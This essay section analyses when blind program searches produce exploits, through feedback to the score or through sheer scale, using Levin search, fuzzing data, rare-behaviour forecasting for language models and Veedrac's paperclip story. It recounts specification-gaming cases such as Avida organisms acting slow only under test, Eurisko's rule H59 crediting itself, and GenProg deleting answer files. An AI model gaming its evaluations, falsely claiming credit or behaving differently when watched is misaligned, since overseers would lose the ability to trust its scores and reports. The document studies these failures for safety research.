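This rules out the fastest-program example from the 2019 thread, at least for Levin search. Even if the code for the radio signals, the theft and the purchase added only 100 bytes (800 bits), the program would have to be 2^800 times faster than one without the exploit. Schmidhuber remarks that factors beyond 2^500 make no sense in this universe. An exploit that shuts down one competing process might need only a few extra bits, but it would also save much less time.

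The number of bits needed to specify an exploit depends on the programming language. If the search chooses among 32 equally likely instructions, each takes five bits, so 20 bits specify four instructions. Shutting down another process might take four instructions in a language with a command for it, and thousands in a language that only moves numbers between registers. Schmidhuber lets the designer include whole programs as single instructions and set their probabilities, so even a long program can be likely. His solver also stores each successful program in memory, where later programs can call it. An exploit that solved one task could need only a few bits in the next, because a later program would need only its address.

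Giving program length less weight can also make exploits much easier to select. For programs that people will run many times, Sun and colleagues consider criteria that do this, such as the square root of l plus the base-2 logarithm of t. Under this criterion, going from 16 bits to 36 raises the length term from 4 to 6, so the longer program has to be only four times faster to compensate. Under Levin's criterion, the same 20 extra bits require a program about a million times faster. A search using the square-root criterion will therefore accept exploits that Levin search would practically never reach first.

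Which side effects can return to the score depends on how "time" is defined. Sun and colleagues count the steps a program executes, and faster hardware doesn't reduce that number. Schmidhuber counts the time the search spends creating, running and testing a program. If the search measures this with a real clock, a candidate gains by speeding up its own test as well as by computing faster.

### Benefits that every candidate shares

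Some effects help all candidates at once, for example by freeing memory on a machine they share. Suppose candidate A takes 10 seconds and candidate B takes 12, and B does something that halves both times, to 5 and 6 seconds. A scorer that only ranks candidates places B second with or without the effect, so B gets no credit for the improvement.

A fixed deadline changes this. If candidates must finish within 8 seconds, neither passes without the effect and both pass with it. B's survival now depends on its side effect, so there is a feedback path. But A benefits just as much, so the effect still doesn't help B displace A. Levin search has deadlines of this kind, since each program gets at most P(q)·T. Anything that speeds up the whole machine helps the search find a solution sooner, but if the program that caused the speedup fails, the search discards it, and some later program succeeds because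 of the speedup.

The benefit can also count when someone compares whole searches. The Price equation has a version for such cases, which splits the covariance between copying and the trait into two parts:

Cov(w, z) = covariance between group averages + average covariance within groups

Suppose two machines each hold 100 programs. Ten programs on machine 1, and none on machine 2, have an effect that speeds up everything on their machine. An engineer sees machine 1's better results and takes two copies of each of its programs, but only one copy of each program on machine 2. The overall share of programs with the effect rises from 10 in 200, or 5%, to 20 in 300, or 6.7%. The share on machine 1 stays at 10% because all programs there did equally well. Choosing between machines cannot raise the overall share above 10% unless the share within machine 1 also rises.

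Okasha and Otsuka use the same split for altruism in animals. Groups with many altruists do better than other groups, but within each group the altruists do worse than their neighbours. A candidate that spends its own time improving the machine for all the candidates on it is in the altruist's position, so a search that compares it only with candidates on the same machine will tend to remove it.

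An effect counts as shared only if it affects every score in the comparison. Many searches save a candidate's score and never run the candidate again. If A's time of 10 seconds was saved before B sped up the machine, the search compares B's 6 seconds with A's old time, and B wins. Under OpenEvolve's rule, B would take A's cell, although A would win a fair rerun. Every later candidate gets the same advantage over old scores, so such a search would reward B for running early.

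Some acceptance rules also depend on the size of a cost difference, not just its direction. Under STOKE's rule, if a shared effect halves both costs, a gap of 10 units shrinks to 5, and the worse program's chance of being accepted rises from about 37% to about 61%. The search then accepts worse programs more often, even though the candidates' ranking is unchanged. Subtracting the same amount from both costs would not affect the acceptance probability.

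### Corrupted scores and leaked answers

Exploits in the declared output, such as the sorting candidate's empty list, need no hidden route to the score, because the scorer already reads that output. To corrupt the scorer, a candidate has to change the code, memory or files that produce the score. The computer scientist Stuart Russell hypothesized that an advanced AI system would seek to manipulate its objective function or its human overseer, which Everitt and colleagues interpret as an instrumental control incentive. A blind search can corrupt a scorer without such an advanced system, because it only has to keep a program that happened to write to that code, memory or those files.

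Writing to the right memory location is the difficult part, and the value the program writes there may matter little. Suppose the scorer stores a score between 0 and 100 as a 32-bit signed number and never checks the range. Random bits in that location represent a number above 100 almost half the time, which beats any legitimate score. A crash can have a similar result. If the scorer counts errors and a candidate crashes it before it has counted any, the record may show zero errors, the best possible result. An engineer can test for this path by scoring the same output on a separate machine and checking whether the candidate keeps its rank.

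Answers leak when a candidate can read the expected results, perhaps from a test file or from memory that the scorer did not clear. The information enters the candidate through an inward channel and returns to the scorer in the declared output. Everitt and colleagues say a variable has "value of information" if seeing it before the decision would allow a higher utility. The expected answers have high value of information because copying them gives a perfect score on the stored tests. For the blocking test, an engineer can put wrong answers where candidates might look and have the scorer use the right ones from somewhere else. Only candidates that copy the answers will then lose their score.

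Partial credit makes leaks easier for a blind search to find. Copying a single value from the wrong part of memory may let a program pass one test, which can be enough for the search to keep the program and build on it. If the scorer gives credit only when all answers are correct, the first useful proposal has to copy them all at once.

### The store, rivals and later rounds

The search usually keeps its candidates in files or a database. A candidate that can write to this store can survive without a good score, for example by adding copies of itself or damaging the records of other programs. The blocking test therefore measures whether the search keeps a candidate, not just what score it gets. In systems without a scorer, selection acts only on survival in the store. Schmidhuber's solver protects its store by making successful programs unwritable, though later programs can copy them and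 edit the copies.

Harming rivals helps a candidate in a relative comparison but not under a fixed deadline, which is the reverse of a shared benefit. If B takes 12 seconds and slows A from 10 seconds to 13, B beats A. In a large store, though, harm to one rival mostly helps the other rivals. Suppose again that 10 of 1,000 programs have the effect. If each of the 10 eliminates one program without it, their share rises only from 1% (10 in 1,000) to 1.01% (10 in 990). The gain is large only if a candidate harms most of its competitors and spares its own relatives. Candidates can harm each other only if they run at the same time or share something that lasts from one run to the next.

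Side effects that last from one run to the next can also help the candidate itself. A scorer may run a candidate on the same inputs 1,000 times to get a reliable timing. If the candidate saves its answers during the first run, it can read them back in the other 999, and almost any summary of the timings will make it look fast. Saved data can also help a candidate's descendants in later rounds, but if every program can use the data equally well, the benefit is again shared. An engineer can test whether descendants benefit by comparing a candidate's runs on a freshly reset machine with its runs on one that its ancestors have used.

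Schmidhuber's solver resets memory after each program by saving a cell's old value when the program first changes it, then restoring only the changed cells when the program ends. The reset takes no longer than the program's run. But Schmidhuber concedes that the method loses part of its theoretical foundation when the environment can't be reset exactly. A real robot arm, unlike a simulated one, may not return exactly to its starting position. Searches on physical equipment therefore usually leave some traces of earlier candidates, and the question is whether those traces favour the candidates that left them.

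### People who choose the winners

In many searches, a person decides which programs to develop further, which runs to continue or which result to use. Anything that influences these choices can affect whether a candidate survives, even if the scorer ignores it. For example, a program that prints a tidy progress report may look more promising than an equally good one that prints nothing.

People can also select against an effect. An engineer who notices that a candidate has filled the disk will probably delete the candidate, so the blocking test gives a negative result for that effect. But the engineer will keep a candidate that does just as much damage where nobody looks.

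The engineer can also select for side effects that the scorer gave no credit for. An engineer who runs 20 searches on 20 machines and continues only the most successful one selects for whatever made that search do well, including a side effect that sped up every candidate on its machine equally. To test whether a side effect influences such choices, a colleague can show the engineer each result twice, once with the effect and once without it, without saying which is which.

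## How likely a search is to hit an exploit by scale alone

The feedback-loop condition describes which effects a blind search will favour. The argument from scale is that a long enough search will try a candidate that does harm on its first run, before the scorer can reject it.

The argument is stronger if it covers every possible exploit instead of just one. Suppose a machine has a million flaws, and a random proposal has a one in a trillion chance of triggering any given one. A search of ten billion candidates then has only a 1% chance of triggering the specific flaw its engineer worried about, but it should trigger flaws about 10,000 times in all. Listing the flaws beforehand doesn't guarantee protection, because Lampson doubted that any such list could be complete.

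### Exploits tried and exploits kept

If a search makes N proposals and each has a probability p of containing a certain exploit, the expected number of exploits tried is N·p. Here p is the base rate, which is the probability before any selection. If the proposals are independent, the probability of trying at least one exploit is

1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−Np)

If the base rate of exploits is one in a billion, a search of ten billion candidates will try N·p = 10 exploits on average, and the chance of trying at least one is 99.995%. One in a billion is roughly the chance of drawing six specific instructions in a row from a set of 32, since 32^6 is about 1.07 billion. At half a million test runs a second, STOKE would reach ten billion in about six hours. The random version of AlphaDev went through 31 trillion programs, which at the same base rate would include about 31,000 exploits.

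If the search keeps one candidate in a thousand and the exploit doesn't affect which ones, the expected number of exploits kept is 10 × 0.001, or 0.01, so there is about a 1% chance that the search keeps any. If the exploit instead raises a candidate's score enough to guarantee survival, the search keeps all ten, a thousand times the expected number in the first case. It then builds on them, and the number of copies grows from round to round.

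Without a feedback path, the final program is even less likely to contain an exploit. If 1,000 accepted changes lead from the starting program to the final one, and each had a one-in-a-billion chance of adding the exploit, the final program has about a one-in-a-million chance of containing it. An engineer who inspects only the final program will therefore almost always find no exploit, even though the search ran about ten of them.

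The strongest argument for the scale view is that an exploit can do harm during evaluation even if the search then discards it. If each exploit has a probability h of doing damage when it runs, the expected number of damaging runs is N·p·h. The formula doesn't include the rule for keeping candidates, so changing that rule can't reduce the number of exploits below ten unless it also changes what the search proposes next. Whether ten runs matter depends on the exploit. Ten programs that each fill a temporary folder are a nuisance, but even one program would be a disaster if it destroyed the only copy of a database.

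The formula is also less informative when proposals resemble each other. Most blind searches make small changes to programs they have kept, so a search may propose an exploit thousands of times if its current program is close to it, and may never propose it otherwise. An average of ten proposals per search could mean that one search in a thousand proposes the exploit 10,000 times and the other 999 never do.

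### Exploits that take several steps

The base rate falls very quickly as an exploit becomes more complicated. Suppose that an exploit requires five specific changes to a program, and that a proposal makes any given one of them with probability 10^(−4). A single proposal that makes all five has a probability of

(10^(−4))^5 = 10^(−20)

so the search needs about 10^20 trials on average. At half a million trials a second, this takes more than six million years. If each change raises the score, however, the search can keep the first one and wait for the second. Each wait lasts 10,000 trials on average, so all five take about 50,000 trials, or a tenth of a second. If the changes can come in any order, the total is only about 23,000, because at the start any of the five will do.

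If each of k changes has probability p, finding them all at once takes about 1/p^k trials, while finding them one at a time takes about k/p. The scale view is therefore convincing for exploits that a single lucky proposal can contain, and much weaker for long sequences of actions such as the radio signal, theft and purchase in the fastest-program example. A few missing rewards don't rule out an exploit, though. If one of the first four changes brings no benefit until the next one arrives, the search has to find the two together, which takes about 100 million trials. A search of ten billion trials is long enough for that, but it probably won't find three changes that bring no benefit until all three are present, since that takes about a trillion.

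These figures assume that the search immediately loses any unrewarded change, which is too strict for a search that accepts neutral changes, as STOKE does. If a proposal removes a given neutral change with probability one in a hundred, the current program contains that change about 1% of the time, by the earlier formula a/(a + r). If all five changes are neutral, the search will then assemble the exploit after roughly 2 × 10^11 trials instead of 10^20, which takes about five days at half a million trials a second. This is a point in favour of scale, but it requires that a partial exploit not lower the program's score, and most changes to a short program break something when every instruction is needed.

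Even a harmful first step can survive long enough to be useful. Barton and Zuidema (2003), in *Evolution*, explain that a mutation which reduces fitness by a fraction s persists for about 1/s generations. If it arises at rate µ₁, and the mutation that makes it useful arises at rate µ₂, then successful pairs arise at a rate of about

µ₁µ₂/s

With both rates at 10^(−4) and a loss of 1%, this is 10^(−6), a hundred times the rate at which both mutations occur in the same copy. With a loss of 50%, it is only twice that rate. A search is therefore much more likely to cross a shallow dip in the score by chance than a deep one.

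### An experiment with rewarded and unrewarded steps

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues tested how much the intermediate rewards matter. They used Avida, a software platform in which programs copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for processor time. Each population began with 3,600 identical 50-instruction programs that could only copy themselves. A program ran faster if it also computed any of nine logic functions on 32-bit strings. The rewards ranged from a factor of 2 for the simplest to a factor of 32 for the hardest, EQU, which outputs a 1 wherever two input strings agree and a 0 wherever they differ. The instruction set contained only one logic operation, and EQU requires at least five uses of it, coordinated with instructions that move the intermediate results.

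EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when all nine functions earned a reward, but in none of 50 when only EQU did. The populations without intermediate rewards never evolved EQU despite testing more programs, an average of 21.5 million different ones each compared with 12.2 million in the other group. They tested more because their programs stayed shorter and reproduced faster.

A rough calculation makes the lack of successes unsurprising. The shortest program for EQU that Lenski and colleagues could write by hand has 19 instructions, and there are about 8 × 10^26 sequences of that length. The 50 unsuccessful populations tested about a billion programs between them. If these had been random 19-instruction sequences, the chance of including the handwritten one would have been about one in 10^18. Even if a trillion other sequences had worked equally well, the chance of including a working one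 would have been about one in a million. The real programs were longer and descended from each other, so this calculation gives only a rough idea of how unlikely pure chance was to succeed.

The result also shows that a feedback path isn't always enough. EQU had one in both groups, with the largest reward available, but a search can't benefit from a reward at the end of a long sequence if it never completes the sequence. The same holds for an exploit of similar complexity, unless some of its partial versions also raise the score or at least do little damage.

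It matters less which partial versions earn a reward. Lenski and colleagues ran ten more populations in each of 36 environments where one or two of the simpler functions earned nothing. EQU evolved in 124 of these 360 populations (34%), compared with 46% when all the simpler functions earned a reward. It evolved at least once in every environment, and the populations reached it by many different routes. An engineer who finds one intermediate step toward an exploit and stops rewarding it may therefore slow the search only slightly.

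Some lines of descent reached EQU through harmful changes. In one population that Lenski and colleagues traced in detail, EQU appeared at the 111th change. The 110th had destroyed one of the simpler functions and cut fitness by more than half, but when they reversed it, EQU disappeared, so the program needed that change. Three of the 23 successful lines depended in this way on a harmful change immediately before EQU. Barton and Zuidema attribute this partly to Avida's high mutation rate, 0.0025 per instruction copied, and consider such pairs of changes unlikely in most living organisms. The designer of a program search can set the mutation rate as high as they like, so the search may be closer to Avida than to nature in this respect.

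### What more machines achieve in fuzzing

Random variation can find real software flaws in large numbers. Software testers search blindly for flaws with fuzzers, tools that feed a program huge numbers of randomly generated or randomly altered inputs and watch for crashes. Google has used more than 25,000 machines for this since late 2016. *Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) reports that Google's fuzzing found about 16,000 bugs in the Chrome browser and 11,000 in more than 160 other projects.

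To measure how the number of discoveries grows with the number of machines, Böhme and Falk ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 programs, using more than four years of processor time. They fuzzed 263 programs for six hours at a time, four times each, and another 25, all with at least one known vulnerability, for six hours at a time, 20 times each. They fuzzed six more for 96 hours at a time, ten times each, and one of these for 90 days. They simulated larger numbers of machines by rescaling the clock, so that a crash after 64 minutes on one machine counted as a crash after one minute on 64 machines. This assumes that the machines share all their findings instantly, so in practice the same discoveries would take more machines.

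They found that twice as many machines find the same bugs in half the time, but each additional bug found within the same time takes exponentially more machines. If going from 25,000 machines to 2.5 million turns up five new bugs, going from 2.5 million to 250 million should turn up at most another five.

Both results follow from the formula for the chance of hitting something at least once. For a single bug, that chance rises almost in proportion to the number of trials until it passes one half. For a collection of bugs with different base rates, the expected number found is the sum of their separate chances. Böhme and Falk simulated up to 1,000 bugs whose base rates were spread evenly over 32 successive halvings. With 1,000 bugs, each doubling of the trials adds about 1,000/32, or 31, to the expected number found, however many trials have already been run. The law does not hold if all bugs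 are equally likely or if only one is left.

This weakens the scale view's claim that a large enough search will eventually find everything. Making a search a thousand times as long takes about ten doublings, so it adds only about ten times as many new kinds of exploit as a single doubling does. But the longer search also runs each exploit it could already reach a thousand times as often, so a single common flaw could do serious damage through repetition even if new kinds are rare.

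Fuzzing is imperfect evidence for what a blind search does by accident, since its users want to find flaws. Both fuzzers keep inputs that reach new parts of the program and alter them further, so they can build on an input that gets only halfway to a bug. A crash is also easier to cause than a useful attack, because an attacker usually needs several further, specific steps to turn the flaw behind the crash into control over the machine.

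In a preliminary experiment, Böhme and Falk compared 32 fuzzers that shared their finds with 32 that didn't. Without sharing, the fuzzers covered new code little better than fuzzers that kept no promising inputs. For a program search, this means that trials on separate machines all count toward N when an exploit takes one step, but not in the same way when it takes many, because a search on one machine can't build on a step found on another unless someone copies it over.

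### Accidents in ordinary software

So far the base rate has depended on how many specific instructions an exploit requires. That is a good guide when an effect needs a carefully built program, but some effects don't need one. In *MOESI-prime*, Loughlin, Saroiu and colleagues (2022) recorded the memory traffic of ordinary cloud programs on a server configuration that a major cloud provider uses. Some of these programs exceeded the access rates at which rowhammer bit flips become possible, though researchers used to think that only deliberately written code accessed memory that intensely. The cause was the way the processors kept their copies of shared data consistent, and Loughlin and colleagues propose a change to that mechanism that avoids the problem with almost no loss of speed.

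Estimating the base rate from the length of the shortest known attack would have greatly understated the risk from these programs. The relevant number is the probability that a program has the effect for any reason, and a common programming pattern may be enough to cause it. This supports the central claim of the scale view, that the disturbance can occur without intention or selection.

However, this evidence doesn't show actual harm. Loughlin and colleagues measured how often programs accessed memory, not how many bits flipped, and servers have some protection against such faults, although it isn't complete. The programs were also large workloads spread over several processors. A candidate of 20 instructions that works on three numbers has much less opportunity to share data between processors. Because an accidental bit flip has no chosen target, it may corrupt a document or crash a machine,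 but it is very unlikely to have the effect of a planned attack.

Chance is therefore a much better explanation for crude damage than for directed damage. There are so many ways to crash a machine, fill a disk or corrupt a file that their combined base rate may be high even if each one is rare. There are far fewer ways to send a particular message to a particular computer. More specific outcomes also need more steps, which makes a search less likely to reach them by scale alone.

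### Estimating a base rate before the event

Calculating N·p requires knowing p, and usually nobody does. An engineer might run a million random candidates in a closed test environment and find no exploit. If the base rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^1,000,000, which falls to 5% when p is about three in a million. The test therefore rules out higher base rates at 95% confidence, but not lower ones. At a rate of three in a million, a search of ten billion candidates would still be expected to try about 30,000 exploits. To show with the same confidence that the expected number is below one, the engineer would need about 30 billion test runs without an exploit, three times as many runs as the search itself.

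Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to do better for language models. Developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, but users may send it billions. The method relies on the fact that a model's answers are partly random. For each query, Jones and colleagues estimate an elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows some unwanted behaviour. This can be a very small number, and it carries information even if the behaviour never occurs in the test. If n queries have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance that at least one answer shows the behaviour is

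1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This is the earlier formula with a different base rate for each trial. Most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the method forecasts how high those probabilities will be in a larger sample. It assumes that the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks in magnitude by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the highest probability is 10^(−8) among 100 queries and 10^(−6) among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, so the forecast is 10^(−4.5) for 10,000 queries and about 10^(−3.4), or one in 2,400, for 100,000. In practice, the method fits a line to the ten highest values in the test.

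Jones and colleagues tried this on models from the AI company Anthropic, with queries that sought dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. They used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of these forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. They also found that the combined risk can be high even when no single query has a high probability, which is the scale view's main claim in a different setting. Underestimates are the dangerous errors, and for the highest single probability the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

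In a blind program search, the program that the search is currently changing corresponds to a query, and the probability that a random change turns it into an exploit corresponds to the query's elicitation probability. This probability is zero or close to it for most programs, but it may be 10^(−4) for a program one change away from an exploit. Because the search's code sets the probability of every change, an engineer can sometimes calculate this number exactly, but only if they already know what the exploit looks like.

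The comparison also has an important weakness here, because Jones and colleagues assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries. A program search violates this assumption by design, since it keeps the best programs and bases its next proposals on them. If an exploit's early steps raise the score, the search moves towards programs that are increasingly likely to contain it, and a forecast from the first thousand rounds will be much too low. If they don't, the forecast may be reasonably accurate, though the experiments by Jones and colleagues extend only to samples at most a thousand times larger than the test.

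### Veedrac's argument

Veedrac's essay supports the argument from scale only in part. In it, an engineer has built a very capable language model and has been careful not to make it an agent. The model only predicts text, and its training never rewarded it for acting on the world. The engineer asks it how to get a lot of paperclips. Its first answer is to buy them. When the engineer asks for something better, it writes a short program that would prompt a language model for a list of strategies, have it write code for each one, and run the code.

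In one version of the story, the engineer reads the program and decides not to run it. In another, the program runs, and its parts begin to write more programs, measure their own progress and take over more of the available computers. Some branches fail, but only one needs to survive and improve. The result is a system that pursues paperclips at any cost, although the original model had no goals.

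Veedrac concludes that the danger comes from optimality, the ability to find very good answers to general problems, and that agents are only one of the tools such answers can involve. Banning one tool doesn't help for long. If the model may not call itself, it can suggest calling a different model. If it may only advise on building a factory, its best advice may be a technology that someone could use to kill everyone. Powerful methods are dangerous because they work, so a system good enough at finding methods that work will find dangerous ones.

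Veedrac's story hardly bears on blind search, because the model in it writes its program using knowledge of language models, scripts and online shops. Veedrac says explicitly that the model considered what the program would achieve, which random mutation doesn't do. In terms of N·p, the story has a tiny N and a large p, since the engineer asks two questions and the second answer contains the dangerous program. The argument from scale for blind search depends on an enormous N making up for a tiny p. The harm in the story also comes from the declared output, which the feedback-loop condition doesn't cover.

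Two parts of the essay concern blind search. The first is a general claim that things break when people optimize widely and hard enough. It includes no base rate, so nobody can use it to decide whether a given search should run for an hour or a year. The second is an analogy with evolution, a blind process that produced humans, whose societies now pursue goals that evolution never selected for. This shows that a blind search can build something that optimizes in its own way. But intelligence presumably helped our ancestors survive at many stages, so evolution is a better example of stepwise discovery with feedback than of a lucky hit.

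Veedrac is right that a very good answer to an innocent question can be dangerous even when nothing rewards the search for harm. A reader of the feedback-loop condition could easily miss this and assume that such a search is harmless. After a blind search, someone should therefore inspect the winning program before running it anywhere important, even when no side effect could have influenced its score.

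### Where the predictions differ

The two views lead to different predictions about the same search. The table uses the earlier figures, a base rate of one in a billion and a search that keeps one candidate in a thousand. It counts only exploits that arise from a new random change, not copies descended from them.

| Search | Exploits tried | Exploits kept |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion candidates, no feedback path | 10 | 0.01 |
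| 20 billion candidates, no feedback path | 20 | 0.02 |
| 10 billion candidates, exploit guarantees survival | 10 | 10 |

If scale alone explains the exploits, a search will try some that can't affect its score, and it will try twice as many when it runs twice as long. Most will be in discarded candidates, so an engineer has to log what every candidate does to see them. They should be about as common in the first round as in the last if the programs haven't changed much in length or style. They should also be short and mostly pointless, since a file deletion produced by chance is unlikely to help anyone.

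The feedback-loop condition predicts that an exploit that raises the score will make up a growing share of the candidates each round, rising well above the base rate, and that this share will fall after someone blocks the exploit. Exploits that need many steps should appear only in searches where some partial versions raise the score or barely lower it. A single well-documented case of a blind search repeatedly producing a long, coordinated exploit that didn't benefit its score at any stage would be strong evidence against the condition.

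The scale view is testable only if someone commits to a base rate in advance. Otherwise, if a search of ten billion candidates triggers no exploit, the view's defenders can reply that the base rate was lower than they thought. A practical way to set the rate is to plant a harmless flaw in the test environment, such as a memory location that only records when a candidate writes to it. The engineer can calculate how often random proposals should hit it, run the search, and compare the count with N·p. The engineer can then connect the same location to the score and see how quickly the count departs from N·p.

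## What evolved circuits, digital organisms and small learners did

In the mid-1990s, a blind search at the University of Sussex produced an electronic circuit that relied on physical effects missing from its wiring diagram. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes the search and a procedure very close to the blocking test.

### A circuit that depended on unconnected cells

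The circuit ran on a programmable chip, a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections software can set. The search used a 10-by-10 corner of the grid, which takes 1,800 bits to configure. A candidate had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. The circuit had no clock, which would have made this easy, and a signal crosses a cell roughly 100,000 times faster than the waves repeat.

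The search held 50 candidates at a time. It copied the best one unchanged and bred the other 49 mostly from high-ranking parents, with an average of 2.7 random bit changes each. To score a candidate, the equipment loaded it onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and added up the output voltage over each burst. The score was

|k₁·(total for the 1 kHz bursts) − k₂·(total for the 10 kHz bursts)| / 10

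where k₁ and k₂ are nearly equal constants, chosen so that a circuit that merely copied its input to its output would score zero. Earlier attempts had failed with a scorer that registered only whether the output was above or below a threshold, which gave no credit for small improvements. With five seconds for each evaluation, 5,000 generations took two to three weeks. The best circuit made no visible errors after about generation 4,100.

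To find out which cells mattered, Thompson used a program that picked a cell at random, fixed its output at a constant value and scored the circuit again. If the score fell, the program released the cell. Otherwise, it left the cell fixed and tried another. The circuit needed only 32 of the 100 cells. Some of these 32 had no wired route to the output, yet fixing them made the circuit worse. Fixing one of them made the circuit fail badly, although no other cell received the result of its logic operation. Thompson suspected that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic fields.

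The feedback path here is short, running from a cell to its neighbour and then through ordinary wires to the output that the scorer measures. Neighbouring cells presumably disturb each other a little in any circuit, so the search only had to find an arrangement in which the disturbance helped. The circuit really did perform the task, and Thompson had wanted the search to use whatever physics was available, though the chip's makers would probably have called this a misuse of their logic gates.

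The circuit was also adapted to its particular conditions. When Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, and the search needed 100 more generations to restore perfect performance. The circuit worked across the range of about 10°C that the laboratory had experienced during the search, but it made errors when he warmed the chip to 43°C with a light bulb or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the windows. Temperatures outside the range had never affected any candidate's score, so the search could not favour circuits that tolerated them.

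### A radio in place of an oscillator

Paul Layzell ran a similar search with ten transistors on a board of software-controlled switches. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), report that he wanted an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady alternating signal, with a frequency of 25 kHz and no capacitors. For signals above 60 Hz, the score was

a + k·(f_min/f_max)·(f_target − |f_target − f|)

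Here a is the strength of the output, f is its average frequency over 20 samples, and f_min/f_max is close to 1 when the frequency is steady. Slower signals scored only a. Layzell had first rewarded only oscillation, but random circuits almost never oscillated, so he also rewarded strong output, even if it was only noise, to give the search a starting point.

Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well but gave only weak, unstable signals. They seem to have amplified radio signals from nearby computers, and these radio signals stayed steady for the two milliseconds in which the scorer took samples. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial.

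The fastest-program example from the 2019 thread also involved radio, but that program had to transmit, follow a network's rules and commit a theft. This search found a receiver, which requires far less. Random wiring can connect a long metal track to an amplifier, and every increase in amplification raised the score. The radio signals entered through an inward channel and reached the scorer in the declared output. The direct blocking test would be to score the same circuit again with the computers switched off.

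The laboratory's other equipment provided two accidental blocking tests. Some earlier circuits stopped working when someone unplugged the oscilloscope measuring them, because they used it as a path to ground. Such a circuit worked in a simulation that replaced the oscilloscope with a plain resistance, so only the instrument's electrical resistance had mattered. Some oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench, but such a circuit worked again when Bird and Layzell reloaded it, whether the iron was on or off. The circuit was sensitive to small disturbances in its power supply rather than dependent on the iron. This sensitivity did not lower its score as long as no disturbance occurred during measurement.

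### Eurisko and its rules

An older case is Eurisko, a program that invented and tested rules of thumb in fields from war games to chip design. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes how it also made rules for making rules. Each rule had a Worth, a number up to about 1,000 that helped determine how readily Eurisko used the rule. Eurisko also recorded who or what had created each concept. At first every concept listed Lenat, but later a growing number listed the rule that had produced them, according to George Johnson's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*, published by the Alicia Patterson Foundation.

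One of the first rules Eurisko made, H59, soon reached a Worth of 999. Lenat was excited but could not see what it did so well. He eventually found that whenever Eurisko made a conjecture of high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. This false entry in another concept's record raised H59's own Worth because Eurisko gave credit to discoverers. Safeguards were hard to add because the rules had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguard. In the end, Lenat put a small part of the code where no rule could modify it.

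Eurisko's rules used stored knowledge about games, circuits and its own functions to propose changes, so its search was not fully blind. But the false credit would have raised H59's Worth however the rule came about. A random change that wrote a rule's name in the right place would have had the same result.

Two other incidents fit the feedback-loop condition less well. Eurisko once made a rule that all machine-made rules were terrible and that it should eliminate them. By luck, this rule was one of the first it eliminated. The rule's effect harmed the rule itself, but if Eurisko had started elsewhere in its list, it would have eliminated many useful rules first.

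In the other incident, Eurisko was working on its own programming language, Lisp. One of its general rules was to replace a function with another that could often do the same job using fewer resources. Following this rule, it found faster functions that sometimes gave wrong results or were dangerous to use. They were favoured for their speed, and the danger came with it, much like a hitchhiking trait. Eurisko also learned to overwrite data belonging to atoms, the basic objects of Lisp, which wrecked the environment it ran in. Lenat found this damage hard to prevent once Eurisko was able to cause it, and he doesn't mention any rule benefiting from it. This somewhat supports the argument from scale, though Eurisko's knowledge of Lisp made such an accident much more likely than in a random search.

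### Digital organisms under test

Avida's self-copying programs, which Lenski and colleagues used to study complex functions, also exploited a test in a well-known case. Lehman and colleagues report that Charles Ofria wanted to study how organisms adapt to high mutation rates. Organisms earned extra speed for computing logic functions, which would confuse his results, so he tried to remove every mutation that made copying faster. After each mutation, the system paused, measured the mutant in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent.

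Copying speeds stayed constant for a while and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then copied quickly in the main environment. Survival provided the feedback, because an organism that slowed down under test avoided deletion and could then leave more descendants by speeding up afterwards. Since the two environments supplied different inputs, the organisms only had to react to particular numbers to get both benefits.

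Ofria then gave the test environment random inputs like those in the main one, which amounts to blocking the path. The improvement was only partial, because organisms evolved that performed the rewarded functions at random. An organism that did so half the time had about a 50% chance of looking slow during the test. That may seem a poor bargain, but a new mutant takes the test once and its descendants keep the advantage. Suppose that performing the function doubles the number of copies, so that doing it half the time multiplies them by 1.5 on average. After two rounds the mutant's expected number of descendants, relative to its slower rivals, is

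0.5 × 1.5² = 1.125

so the gain has already made up for the risk. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent in the main environment itself, and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

### The program that deleted the answers

Lehman and colleagues also describe GenProg, which repairs faulty programs by mutating them and keeping the versions that pass more tests. It produced the empty-list exploit when researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs used it to repair a sorting program. When another project limited the processor time a program could use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever, since sleeping uses no processor time.

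In a third project, the scorer compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly got perfect scores, although they were still clearly broken. One program had deleted the answer files when it ran. The scorer gave full marks when there were no answers to compare with, so every program scored after the deletion got a perfect score.

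Selection may have had little to do with this case, although people often cite it as a search learning to cheat. Other programs also received perfect scores because of the deletion, so the program responsible could gain an advantage only over programs scored earlier. A single run was enough to delete the files, whether or not the search kept that program. The anecdote therefore supports the argument from scale at least as well as the feedback-loop condition. The deletion's effect on the scores mainly explains why anyone noticed it, since deleting an unrelated file would not have made the scores jump.

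A student tournament in 1997 gives a clearer example of harm to rivals. The game was five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board, and one entry used an evolved neural network whose design let it choose extremely distant squares. The search selected for opening with such a move because it won many games. The opponents' programs expanded their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a loss. In a blocking test, the opponents would store only the occupied squares, and the same move would waste a turn.

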